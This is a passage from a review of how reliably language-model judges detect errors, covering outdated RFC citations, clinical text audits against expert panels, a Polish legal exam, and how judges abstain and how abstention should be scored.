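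The judges were also very cautious, with only one false alarm between them. By the normal-curve formula, d′ is about 1.7 for Sonnet and 2.2 for the word lists, a smaller difference than their 10 and 19 catches suggest. The judges might have caught more with a prompt that encouraged flagging, but Kwon tried only one prompt. The word lists also had an advantage because Kwon had tuned the program on this collection of entries. On entries from business emails, which Kwon had not used for tuning, only about a third of the program's flags were right.

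The ranking reversed on 46 entries written with unusual phrasing to defeat the word lists. Haiku caught 24 of the 26 misleading entries, the word lists caught 15, and neither raised a false alarm. A small judge can therefore notice when an entry drops the doubt expressed in its source. According to Kwon, it does so when the source marks the doubt conspicuously, and tends to miss the change when the entry reads plausibly.

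Asking a narrower question also helped. When Kwon showed Haiku one sentence at a time and asked only whether the sentence expressed doubt, Haiku recognised 79% of the hedged sentences in a set annotated by other researchers. The word list caught 62%, with about the same precision. Checking a clinical note for one fact at a time had a similar advantage over asking for a verdict on the whole note. It is less clear whether the narrow question would catch the entries the judge missed. When Kwon used it to add to the word lists' flags on real entries, all three added flags were wrong, but the word lists had left almost nothing to find.

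The labels are a weak point because one person assigned them without blinding. Kwon alone labelled the separate set of business emails, and a second blind reading of 40 entries gave the same label for only 28.

The errors were also of several kinds. Kwon classified 20 misleading entries from conversations full of hearsay. Eleven had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a limit on the claim, and the other nine had different faults. If these are the same 20 entries as in the table, as they appear to be, Haiku must have missed at least five of the eleven, but Sonnet could have missed as few as one. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a small judge accepts hearsay stored as fact, but little evidence about whether a larger one does.

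Both studies fit the idea that judges mainly check whether the gist of a claim is right. If they checked only the gist, they should also pass an answer that cites an outdated version of the right rule. Leading models did much better than this predicts when they were given only the texts.

### Citations of replaced documents

Shah and colleagues tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that describe how the internet works. The publisher's index records which RFC replaced which, so the researchers didn't need annotators to tell them which citations were out of date. They chose 48 replacements and wrote four answers for each. The wrong answer cited the old RFC as current after its replacement. The other three were correct:

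- The same citation for an earlier date, when the old RFC was still in force.
- A citation of the new RFC.
- A citation of a different old RFC, which a newer one had updated but not replaced.

The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. Shah and colleagues removed every sentence saying that one document had replaced the other, so the judge had to infer this, although two titles still revealed it. A wrong answer counted as caught only if the judge named the replacement as the problem.

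Each judge answered with the texts alone and also with an added line giving the cited document's status. This line came either from a correct record of which documents had been replaced or from a damaged copy with half of the replacements deleted. Where a replacement had been deleted, the line listed the old RFC as "in force". A simple lookup, with no language model, flagged every document that the record listed as replaced.

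| Checker | Texts only | Texts and correct record | Texts and damaged record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 48 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 48 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 48 | 33 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 47 | 23 |
| Lookup in the record alone | – | 48 | 24 |

*Wrong answers caught, out of 48.*

Given only the texts, the judges caught between 31 and 46 of the outdated citations. With the correct record they caught nearly all of them, but the lookup did too, so we can learn almost nothing about the judges from that result. With the damaged record, every judge did worse than with no record.

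The losses came from the 24 deleted replacements. On these, Gemini fell from 23 catches to 1, GPT-5.5 from 23 to 9, Claude from 17 to 9 and Gemma from 13 to 0. In nearly every miss, the judge passed the answer without comment. The drop recurred for all four judges when the researchers deleted a second random half, which shared 12 of its 24 deletions with the first.

Each prompt contained only one line of the record, so the judge couldn't tell how much of the record was missing. The counts can therefore be used to estimate roughly when an incomplete record prevents more catches than it adds. This happens once more than about 7% of replacements are missing for GPT-5.5, 11% for Gemini and a third for Claude and Gemma. The estimate ignores that the record also prevented false alarms. Given only the texts, the judges wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of the 48 RFCs that a newer RFC had updated but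 not replaced. With the correct record, Claude flagged four and the others none.

### Trust in the record

The judges had some reason to trust a line headed as a record lookup, since nothing in the prompt suggested that the record was incomplete. Shah and colleagues tried changing "in force" to the literally true "no replacement recorded", but this helped little, and the judges caught between 0 and 11 of the 24. Adding a warning that the record omitted some replacements brought Gemini back to 22, GPT-5.5 to 23 and Claude to 17, but Gemma only to 5.

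The first three judges began catching errors again, but their false alarms also returned. The warning seems to have made these judges go back to the texts rather than weigh the texts against the record case by case.

Some problems went unreported because of the reply format. When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of possible problems, Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 deleted replacements, GPT-5.5 for two, Gemma for three and Claude for none. Gemini had evidently detected many of the conflicts but had no way to report them before the option was added.

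The counts also suggest a simpler arrangement, in which a program does the lookup, the judge gets only the texts, and either one can flag an answer. With the damaged record, the lookup catches 24 of the 48, and the judge adds any others it finds. GPT-5.5 and Gemini would each reach 47, Claude 41 and Gemma 37, with the same false alarms as when the judge uses the texts alone. Shah and colleagues did not run this combination, but its score follows from their results for the separate parts.

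### Resemblance, dates and legal clauses

Replaced RFCs may be easier to spot from the texts than other replaced documents, because a new RFC often repeats the title and much of the abstract of the one it replaces. The titles were nearly identical in 33 of the 48 cases, and each judge caught at least 29 of these. Of the other 15, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Every updated RFC that a judge wrongly flagged also shared a title with the newer RFC. The judges apparently treated resemblance as a sign of replacement, which works reasonably well for RFCs but might fail for a contract amendment that looks nothing like the original.

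In a pilot, the answers with earlier dates showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was using a different shortcut, flagging old documents whether or not they were still in force. It caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, about as many as the leading judges, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same documents at a date when they were still in force. Its detection rate alone would not have revealed this. Adding two worked examples to the prompt cut these false alarms to 5. The four judges in the main test rarely made this mistake.

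Shah and colleagues had first developed the test on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, using 42 wrong answers citing 14 clauses that had been replaced. They present the results as descriptive only, because their AI-built answer key failed its checks. Human reviewers disagreed with 18 of 60 outcomes and accepted only 23 of 40 supposedly correct answers. The researchers dropped those 18 cases, but false alarms on the remaining correct answers still can't be interpreted.

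The catches are somewhat easier to interpret, and smaller models did badly even when shown both versions of the clause. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 34 of the 42 wrong answers, while five open models caught between 0 and 13. Qwen 2.5 32B objected to something in 35 of the answers but named the replacement in only 4, so counting every objection as a catch would have made it look nearly as good as Claude.

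Qwen 2.5 14B made 13 catches without a status line from the record and 32 with one. The lookup made 31, and had no entry for three of the clauses. When the researchers deleted half of the record's links, in five random selections, the judge and the lookup each caught 42%. The judge found some replacements that were no longer in the record, but missed an equal number that the record still listed.

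## Judges compared with expert panels: verdict distributions and changed conclusions

Researchers who plant errors in a text know the right answer in advance, but they test only the errors they thought to plant. Alternatively, they can have experts rate unaltered texts by people and models, then compare the judge's verdicts with the experts'. These texts contain the kinds of errors that occur in practice, in the same proportions. The ratings also show where experts disagree.

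Comparing judges with expert panels provides no certain answer key. When a judge passes a text that the panel flagged, the judge may have missed an error or the panel may have been too strict. Panels also overlook errors. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, a GPT-4o judge noticed that an answer about asthma included drugs that didn't belong there, an error the human reviewers had missed. A comparison with the panel would count this correct detection as a false alarm.

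### The Essen audit

Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested judges on four collections of German text from a university hospital. Experts had already rated all of them:

| Texts | Number | Experts per text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | 105 | 3 or 4 | Score from 1 to 5 on seven criteria |
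| Summaries of nursing records | 97 | At least 4 | Score from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, yes or no on two |
| Discharge summaries, one by a clinician and one by a model | 35 pairs | 4 | Better text or a tie, on five criteria |
| Sections of letters explaining cancer recommendations to patients | 710 | 2 | Error or no error |

The judges were six open-weight models with 24 to 235 billion parameters. Pakull and colleagues tried four configurations. The baseline prompt gave the criteria as the experts had seen them. Another prompt added the detailed rules from the experts' training, and a third added example judgements. The last configuration took the majority verdict of three of the models, each using the baseline prompt. Every judge ran three times.

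### Serious errors in letters to patients

Two oncologists marked errors in the letters, and a section counted as flawed if either found a major or critical one. The detection rate ranged from 90% for the plain version of Qwen3-235B to 13% for MedGemma 27B, both with the detailed rules. Those rules raised Qwen's rate by about 10 percentage points and lowered MedGemma's by about as much. Example judgements lowered the plain Qwen3-235B's rate by 15 points but raised a smaller Qwen model's by 17. No prompt improved all three verdict formats for any model, and the majority vote brought no measurable benefit.

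With the detailed rules, the version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering caught 62% of the errors, compared with 90% for the version without reasoning. It also caught fewer errors with the other two prompts. Its flags were correct more often, so part of the difference probably comes from a stricter criterion for flagging errors. For GPT-5.4, however, reasoning improved the detection of facts missing from clinical notes.

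The plain version's 90% came with many false alarms. Its agreement with the oncologists was the lowest of any configuration, at 0.517, while the median was about 0.84. These figures are values of Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects agreement for chance:

AC1 = (A − E) / (1 − E), where E = 2π(1 − π)

Here A is the share of texts on which the two raters give the same verdict, and π is the average share of texts they flag. Perfect agreement gives a value of 1.

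The formula allows a rough estimate of the false-alarm rate. The reported miss rate of 10.2% and its confidence interval are consistent with the judge missing nine of about 88 flawed sections. If those counts are right, an AC1 of 0.517 implies that the judge also flagged about a third of the sound sections, and that only a little over a quarter of its flags were correct.

The same calculation shows that AC1 depends little on catching the errors. A judge that passed all 710 sections would agree with the oncologists on 622 of them, or 87.6%. Its AC1 would be about 0.86, slightly above the median of the real judges, while its Cohen's kappa, a more common statistic, would be 0. Pakull and colleagues chose AC1 because kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is rare, but here AC1 is misleadingly high.

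The oncologists' agreement with each other, 0.89, is also less impressive than it looks. If this figure refers to the same serious errors, each oncologist flagged about 60% of the 88 sections, but both flagged only about a quarter. A judge that finds 90% may then be more sensitive than a single oncologist, although it also flags far more sections.

### Conclusions that change when a judge replaces the panel

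A hospital that chooses software using a judge's verdicts needs to know whether an expert panel would have led to the same choice. To test this, Pakull and colleagues replaced the experts with one judge for each verdict format and counted how many conclusions changed. They picked judges that had done well on these same texts, so the results are close to the best achievable with the six models.

The plain Qwen3-235B with the detailed rules, used for error detection, missed 10.2% of the serious errors (95% interval 5% to 18%). The gpt-oss-120b model with example judgements, used for scores and pairs, gave a different score from the panel in 57.2% of cases (48.5% to 64.8%).

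Most of these changes went in one direction. On the report summaries, the judge scored succinctness too high by an average of 1.3 points and accuracy too high by 0.7. It scored thoroughness half a point too low. The inflated accuracy scores are the most worrying, because they could lead a hospital to accept a system that makes factual mistakes. Scoring more texts would not remove a consistent bias like this.

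Agreement statistics can also hide such a bias. For the scores, the audit used AC2, a variant of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. With the usual quadratic weights on a five-point scale, a score that is one point off gets 1 − (1/4)², or 94%, of the credit for an exact match. A judge can therefore be a point too generous on nearly every text and still appear to agree well. On the report summaries, the judges' average AC2 was between 0.62 and 0.87, although every judge was further from the panel's median score than the experts typically were.

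When comparing discharge summaries, the judge chose a different winner from the panel in 41.7% of cases (26.9% to 58.4%). The experts preferred the clinician's summary 84.6% of the time and the model's 7.4%, and called a tie in 8.0% of cases. The judge preferred the clinician's 66.3% of the time and the model's 33.7%, and never called a tie. Someone relying on the judge would still conclude that clinicians write better discharge summaries, but would think the difference was much smaller.

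### Order and authorship

Each judge saw every pair of discharge summaries in both orders. Reversing the order changed 17% of votes for the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, the lowest share of any judge, and 34% for MedGemma, the highest. All the judges matched the experts more often when the clinician's summary came first. When it came second, MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%, while gpt-oss-120b's fell only from 50% to 48%.

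Pakull and colleagues also conclude that every judge favoured text written by a model. Their main evidence is that reversals mostly benefited the model's summary. MedGemma's votes, for instance, moved toward the model's summary in 32% of cases and toward the clinician's in 2%. If these changes occurred when the clinician's summary moved from first to second place, a preference for whichever text comes first would produce the same pattern, because the model's summary would then be first.

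The overall vote is better evidence, because gpt-oss-120b chose the model's summary far more often than the experts did. This difference could still partly reflect random errors, which pull any lopsided vote toward an even split. Judges favoring their own writing is a less likely explanation, because the plain Qwen3-235B wrote the model summaries, and other judges' votes moved toward them more often than its own did.

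### Comparing verdict distributions

A majority label treats a three-to-one vote like a unanimous one. To keep that information, researchers can compare the distribution of the judge's verdicts with the distribution of the experts'. The audit used Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) for this. Let P be the judge's distribution, Q the experts', and M the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

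where each sum runs over the possible verdicts. The result is 0 bits if the distributions are identical and 1 bit if they have no verdict in common.

A hypothetical judge answers "error" in 70% of its runs on a text and "no error" in 30%. If the experts unanimously answered "error", the average distribution is 85/15 and the two sums are 0.104 and 0.234, so the divergence is 0.17 bits. If the experts were evenly split, the average is 60/40, the sums are 0.031 and 0.029, and the divergence is 0.03 bits. The judge's distribution is therefore much closer to the divided panel's than to the unanimous panel's.

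Pakull and colleagues sorted the texts by how strongly the experts agreed. The divergence between the judges' and experts' scores was greatest where the experts were unanimous, whichever prompt the judges used. They take this to mean that judges disagree with experts most in these cases, which could be dangerous because this is where a clinician would most readily trust the verdict.

The finding shows that the judges often failed to reproduce the experts' verdicts on clear cases, but it does not show that they did worse on clear cases than on doubtful ones. The measure is stricter when a panel is unanimous, as the invented example shows and the researchers acknowledge. By a simpler measure, the average distance from the panel's median score, the judges came slightly closer to the experts as consensus rose.

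The pairs showed the reverse pattern, with high divergence where the experts were split. The judges could call the two summaries equally good but rarely did, so they nearly always named a winner even when the panel could not agree on one.

### A judge that matched physicians

Other comparisons with experts have had much better results. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (Collaco, Wood and colleagues, 2026) studied a virtual assistant that answers patients' questions before and after surgery. Two physicians independently classified each of 1,285 exchanges between the assistant and 112 Mayo Clinic patients, then settled their disagreements by discussion, sometimes with a third physician.

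The judge sorted the exchanges into the same four categories, according to whether the question was within the assistant's remit and whether the assistant had handled it properly. It agreed with the physicians 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852. Of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong, it caught 322 (90.2%) and missed 35. It also flagged 50 of the 928 correct ones (5.4%). These detection and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 2.9 under the normal-curve formula, compared with about 1.7 for the most sensitive judge in Essen.

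Replacing the physicians with the judge would barely have changed the overall conclusion. The physicians marked 72.2% of the responses correct and the judge marked 71.1% correct. These totals were close because the judge's misses and false alarms largely cancelled out.

The misses could still matter to individual patients. Collaco and colleagues examined why the judge rejected the 50 correct responses and found that it often required a more specific answer than the physicians did. They did not do the same for the 35 wrong responses it passed, so it is unclear how harmful those were. Not all the errors were subtle. A response also counted as wrong if the assistant failed to find an answer or needlessly sent a patient to the emergency services, and such failures are probably easier to notice than one wrong detail.

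### Fact verification at 93% agreement

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checked summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. The system splits a summary into statements and retrieves up to 50 relevant facts from the record for each. Llama 3.1 70B then labels the statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by these facts. Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, which took 1,618 hours in all.

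The system agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict on 92.7% of sentences from model-written summaries. Pakull and colleagues cite 93.2% from the later published version. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%. Chung and colleagues suggest that the system checks facts better than the average clinician.

But those two figures describe different kinds of statement. On short claims that each contain one fact, the clinicians agreed 88.5% of the time and the system scored 88.8%. On full sentences, the clinicians agreed 84.7% of the time and the system scored 92.7%.

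The comparison also favours the system because its verdicts were checked against a consensus, while each clinician's were checked against those of another fallible clinician. If there are only two possible verdicts and clinicians make independent mistakes, two clinicians who are each right 94% of the time will agree in about 88.5% of cases. Under this rough model, a typical clinician would be right on 94% of the short claims and 92% of the sentences, compared with 88.8% and 92.7% for the system. The system's accuracy is close to that of clinicians, but these numbers don't show that it is better.

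The clinicians also agreed much less about errors than about sound statements. Among statements from model-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, agreement was 31% to 34%. A two-to-one split among three readers gives an agreement of one third, so all three rarely agreed that a statement was unsupported. Selecting statements with at least one negative verdict lowers this figure, because one mistaken verdict is enough to include a statement. Even so, the reference is least certain for the statements that matter most in a test of error detection.

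### Task and rubric

The tasks in these studies differ widely. Chung and colleagues asked judges whether a few retrieved facts supported one statement. The Essen judges had to score qualities such as succinctness, where the right score depends on how brief local clinicians like their summaries. Collaco and colleagues cite another 2026 study in which the best judge matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria, so good agreement on one criterion is weak evidence of agreement on the others.

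The rubric may explain some of the perioperative judge's success. The judge's prompt broke the decision into steps, with worked examples and rules for borderline cases, and the researchers refined it on 132 simulated questions until they were satisfied. Detailed rules alone are evidently not enough, since in Essen they made every model's scores less accurate. Checking the rules against physicians' verdicts and revising them may matter more than their length. The perioperative judge and the assistant it checked both used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they could make the same mistakes, though the comparison with physicians would count any errors the judge missed as a result.

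### Reference material and the Polish examination

Retrieving more reference material clearly helped in fact verification. With the best configuration for sentences, agreement was 92.7% when the system retrieved 50 facts per statement, but 72.8% when it retrieved only five. Agreement also fell to about 65% on summaries written by clinicians, partly because the clinicians had used information missing from the available records. The system often called such statements unsupported when the clinicians said that the record did not address them. Treating the two verdicts as one raised agreement to about 79%.

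A language-model judge can fail to use the right material even when its prompt contains it. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a judgment on a practical case, and the official examining committee marked it. GPT-4o then marked the same judgments with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt.

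| Writer of the judgment | Legal provisions, committee | Legal provisions, GPT-4o | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0/30 | 28/30 | 37/100 | 88/100 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0/30 | 28/30 | 30/100 | 90/100 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0/30 | 28/30 | 8/100 | 85/100 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o's scores would have passed all three candidates, while the committee failed them all. The committee found that the judgments cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, and that one judgment was dated before the appeal it decided. GPT-4o overlooked most of the legal and logical weaknesses. It also scored Bielik's judgment only five points below the best one, although Bielik's was much worse than the others.

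GPT-4o's and the committee's scores were much closer on style and language. GPT-4o gave each candidate 8 out of 10, while the committee gave 7, 7 and 3. The committee, too, at first thought the judgments looked legally sound, and found the faults only on closer reading.

The test covered only three judgments and used one judge, GPT-4o, which was already an older model. The committee apparently knew that models had written the judgments, which may have made it stricter. That could hardly explain a difference of 28 points out of 30 on the provisions, where the errors included citations of articles that don't exist. More likely, GPT-4o marked the text as a whole and never checked each citation against the correct analysis. It might have done better with a prompt that required a verdict on every citation, just as separate verdicts on each fact helped judges detect omissions in clinical notes,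 but Karp and colleagues did not try one.

### How common the errors are

High agreement with experts is better evidence that a judge can detect errors when errors are common. In a study reviewed by Genovese and colleagues, five judges matched clinicians on average 97.6% of the time on whether answers to patients' questions fitted the scientific consensus. Few answers contradicted the consensus, so a judge could score well by approving nearly everything. Average agreement was lower on missing content (68%) and the extent of possible harm (70%). However, the judges caught almost all of 35 answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, so they could recognise at least some clear contradictions.

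The perioperative study is more convincing in this respect because 28% of the responses were wrong. On the simpler question of whether a response was right or wrong, the judge agreed with the physicians on 93.4% of responses, whereas a judge that approved everything would have agreed on 72.2%.

If only 5% of the responses had been wrong and the judge's detection and false-alarm rates had stayed the same, its agreement would have risen slightly, to 94.4%, though it would still have missed one wrong response in ten. A judge that approved every response would have reached 95% agreement.

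## Abstention: judges that never decline and judges that decline too often

A judge that abstains leaves a doubtful case for someone else to settle. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 worked out how to weigh the harm of errors against the harm of declining. For example, if sending a note to a clinician is a tenth as bad as a wrong verdict, the judge should decline whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10%.

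A judge may decline because it lacks the expertise, in which case a different reader might help but more evidence wouldn't. It may also decline because the evidence doesn't settle the question, and then even an expert would need more. An unreadable reply, such as one that breaks the required format, is a technical failure and gives no information about the case. Counting it as an abstention makes the judge look more careful than it is.

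Incomplete evidence doesn't always justify abstaining either. *ClinDet-Bench* (2026) tests whether models recognise when they can reach a conclusion despite missing information. One example uses CHADS₂, a score that adds up points for stroke risk. If the treatment threshold is two points and a patient already has two for an earlier stroke, a missing blood pressure reading cannot change the decision.

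### Ten physicians and nine judges on German exam answers

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, compared how often physicians and LLM judges abstain. Their benchmark, MedQADE, has 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use to revise for their state examination. Each question is a sentence with one gap, and five language models filled the gaps, giving 19,000 answers to mark. In four fifths of the questions, no model had reproduced the flashcard's answer word for word, so the set has more doubtful answers than a random sample would.

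Ten physicians and nine LLM judges marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions. Two physicians marked the answers to each remaining question, and a third voted if any answer lacked a majority. The physicians also rated each question's difficulty.

On the 200 shared questions, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict almost as well as a typical physician agreed with the majority of the other nine (a kappa of 0.694 against 0.709). Their abstention rates were very different:

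| Rater | Kappa | Easiest questions | Second group | Third group | Hardest questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 0.709 | 2.68% | 4.73% | 5.97% | 13.74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.694 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.616 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.541 | 0.08% | 0.08% | 0.21% | 1.38% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.444 | 4.86% | 3.71% | 3.57% | 3.62% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.327 | 5.26% | 7.65% | 6.99% | 7.50% |

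Seven of the nine judges abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never abstained. The two smallest judges abstained most, but their abstention rates were only weakly related to question difficulty. Only GPT-5 Nano's rate rose clearly on the hardest questions, and that increase is based on 11 abstentions.

The agreement figures leave out abstentions, so each physician's score covers only the answers that physician felt able to mark, while Gemini's covers all of them. The comparison may slightly understate how well Gemini did. But Gemini disagreed with the majority on about 12% of answers, or roughly 120 on the shared questions, and gave no warning with any of those verdicts.

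Abstaining didn't rescue the weakest judge. Even with its abstentions left out, Gemma 3 4B agreed with the physicians on only 69% of answers.

### Why the judges had little reason to abstain

The instructions discouraged abstention. They described the judge as a medically knowledgeable person but allowed it to abstain only if it lacked the medical expertise to mark the answer, so a model that follows the role has almost no grounds to abstain. The rubric also told raters to mark vague answers as incorrect, which removed another reason to abstain.

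The prompt also included the flashcard's own answer. Philipp and colleagues described it as context rather than a grading key, but a judge can still compare the two answers, which takes much less expertise than marking from memory. The physicians saw the same answer and still abstained, so its inclusion can't explain the whole difference.

Specialisation may explain more of it. The questions cover all of medicine, but eight of the ten physicians work in neurology departments. A neurologist has good reason to abstain on an unfamiliar question about skin disease, while a language model has been trained on at least some text about every specialty. The physicians' abstention rates also varied a lot, with the middle half ranging from 7% to 41% on the hardest questions.

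The physicians' abstentions are linked to difficulty partly because their own ratings defined it. A physician who finds a question unfamiliar may both rate it as hard and abstain. The physicians also agreed poorly on which questions were hard, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of only 0.208. A judge that abstained on questions that were difficult in some other way would therefore show no link between abstention and difficulty in this table.

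The researchers also set the judges' reasoning to the lowest or nearly the lowest level available and allowed them to return only labels. GPT-5.4 found more missing facts in clinical notes when it could reason first. More reasoning might also help judges detect uncertainty, but the researchers didn't test that in this study.

In MedQADE, the judge agreed closely with physicians without ever abstaining. This result doesn't show that abstaining would have helped, because that depends on whether the judge would have abstained on the cases it got wrong. Philipp and colleagues make the same point and call for tests that measure this.

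Models can also abstain too rarely when information is missing. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on answering medical questions, not on judging answers. Annotators thought a clinician would decline to answer 38 of 49 altered questions. The model declined only 5 of those 38, along with 2 that a clinician could have answered.

### Judges marking their own answers

Five of the nine judges had also written some of the answers, so Philipp and colleagues could check for self-preference. They compared each judge's marks on its own answers with the average marks that judges from other model families gave the same answers. Four of the five marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points higher, while Qwen3-4B marked its own 4 points lower. When judges marked answers from another model in their own family, the marks were 4 to 12 points higher in five of six comparisons. In the sixth,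 Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash 6 points lower.

Comparing marks on the same answers rules out answer quality as the cause of apparent self-preference, but not general leniency. A judge that approves too many answers from every model will also seem to favour its own. A fairer test would subtract the judge's leniency toward unrelated models.

Self-preference can also occur without a model recognising its own work. If a model has learned the false claim that a drug treats a disease, it may give that claim as an answer and later approve the answer because of the same mistake. It would be confident both times, so an option to abstain would do little to catch the error.

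### Ten judges on the same evidence

Results differ greatly in fact-checking. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave ten open-weight judges the same evidence for 293 claims from two Wikipedia-based collections (FEVER and FEVER 2.0) and one collection of real-world claims (AVeriTeC). A judge could call a claim supported or refuted, report conflicting evidence, or abstain by answering "not enough information", which was a judgement about the evidence rather than about its own expertise.

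The reference label was "supported" or "refuted" for 215 of the claims. The ten judges' final verdicts on these claims were "not enough information" 476 times (22%). The judges gave that verdict themselves in 391 cases. In the other 85, a program changed a different verdict to "not enough information" after the judge replied.

| Judge | "Not enough information", of 215 claims | Judge's own verdict | Imposed by a rule | Failed replies, of all 293 claims |
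|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 17 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 28 | 20 | 8 | 11 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 37 | 27 | 10 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 40 | 32 | 8 | 22 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 43 | 39 | 4 | 13 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44 | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50 | 43 | 7 | 2 |
| Phi-4 14B | 60 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 75 | 54 | 21 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 82 | 79 | 3 | 0 |

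The researchers counted failed replies separately from abstentions, which can change the ranking. Combining the two could have raised DeepSeek-R1's total from 40 to as many as 62, more than Phi-4's.

Many abstentions fell on the same claims. No judge abstained on 76 of the 215 claims, and at least seven judges abstained on 26. If the judges had abstained independently at the rates in the table, about 16 claims would have had no abstentions and probably none would have had seven or more. Something about the claims or the evidence must have caused many of the abstentions.

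Nobody checked whether the ten judges were given sufficient evidence, so some abstentions may have been right. In the study's main experiment, which used similar small collections built from the annotators' own evidence, one search returned the complete reference evidence for 226 of 228 claims. The ten judges therefore probably had complete evidence in most cases too.

### What the judge would not infer

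In the main experiment, Qwen 3.5 9B judged all the claims, and 33 claims with complete evidence and a decisive reference label ended up labelled "not enough information". The judge itself abstained on 15 of these. One was the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film. The annotators took evidence that it is science fiction as a refutation, but a film can be both science fiction and horror.

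In four of the 15 cases, the claim had been traced to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted that as a refutation, but the judge answered that the evidence didn't address the event itself. In other cases, the judge skipped a simple step, such as dividing one number by another to check a percentage. The judge seems to have required a more explicit refutation than the annotators did, but this reading is tentative because another language model, Claude, sorted the cases into categories.

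The same judge also abstained too rarely when it searched a larger collection. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", it got 49 right with the small collections and only 14 with all of Wikipedia. In 48 of the 51 errors it gave a decisive verdict. Abstaining was easier with the small collections because they contained nothing on the subject for 39 of the 65 claims. Related text may have led the judge to give verdicts without enough evidence, or it may have found real evidence that the annotators had missed. The researchers didn't check which.

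### When a rule makes the judge look cautious

The other 18 of the 33 abstentions came from validation rules. The judge had to give a verdict, assess each passage, and state how much of the claim the evidence covered. A program changed a decisive verdict to "not enough information" if the reply failed a check. For example, a "supported" verdict needed at least one passage that the judge had marked as supporting the claim.

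The judge was given the claim that Labor Day cannot honour workers' contributions. It found a passage showing that the holiday does honour them, marked the passage as refuting the claim and reasoned that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch and replaced the verdict with "not enough information". Anyone who saw only the final output would conclude that the judge had been too cautious, when it had actually reached the right answer and entered the wrong verdict.

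This happened with eight of the ten judges in the other experiment. In 27 of their changed verdicts, every passage assessed with confidence supported the opposite of what was in the verdict field. In 19 of those 27, the verdict the passages supported matched the reference label.

A second rule caused more damage. It required an extra check on claims about what someone had said, which it identified by words such as "declared" and "announced". The check therefore ran on a claim that officials had declared a first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County by a certain date, and it blocked a correct refutation. It also ran on "35% of revenue goes to states", because the program treated "states" as a verb. In the main experiment, the check blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were correct.

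Together, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 real-world claims from 71 to 65. Their effect varied between judges in the ten-judge experiment, even though it left out the check on reported speech. Qwen 3.5 9B gained four correct verdicts overall, while Muse Glimmer lost 15, largely because it often reported too little coverage to satisfy a rule.

Pavlíček and colleagues don't recommend removing the rules, since readers can't check a verdict that cites no passage. But to find out whether a judge is too cautious, a developer has to record its verdict before and after the rules are applied. If the rules are responsible, changing the prompt to make the judge less cautious would be the wrong fix.

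### How scoring can hide abstentions

The two studies also score abstentions differently. Philipp and colleagues exclude them when calculating agreement, so abstaining doesn't count against a judge. Pavlíček and colleagues treat "not enough information" as a verdict that can be wrong, so unnecessary abstentions lower a judge's accuracy.

*ROUNDS* (2026), a study of diagnosis by language models, reports accuracy both ways. Let n be the number of items, b the number of abstentions and c the number of correct verdicts. Then

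accuracy on all items = c / n

accuracy on answered items = c / (n − b)

Coverage is the share of items the judge answers, (n − b) / n, where n is the number of items and b is the number it declines to answer. Selective risk is the error rate on the items it answers, or one minus its accuracy on those items.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 items and wrong on 20. If it declines ten of the items it would have got wrong, its accuracy on answered items rises to 80/90, or 89%, although it hasn't got a single extra item right. A judge that declines ten items at random gains nothing:

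| Judge | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy, all items | Accuracy, answered items | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Declines ten of its errors | 80 | 10 | 10 | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| Declines ten at random | 72 | 18 | 10 | 72% | 80% | 90% |

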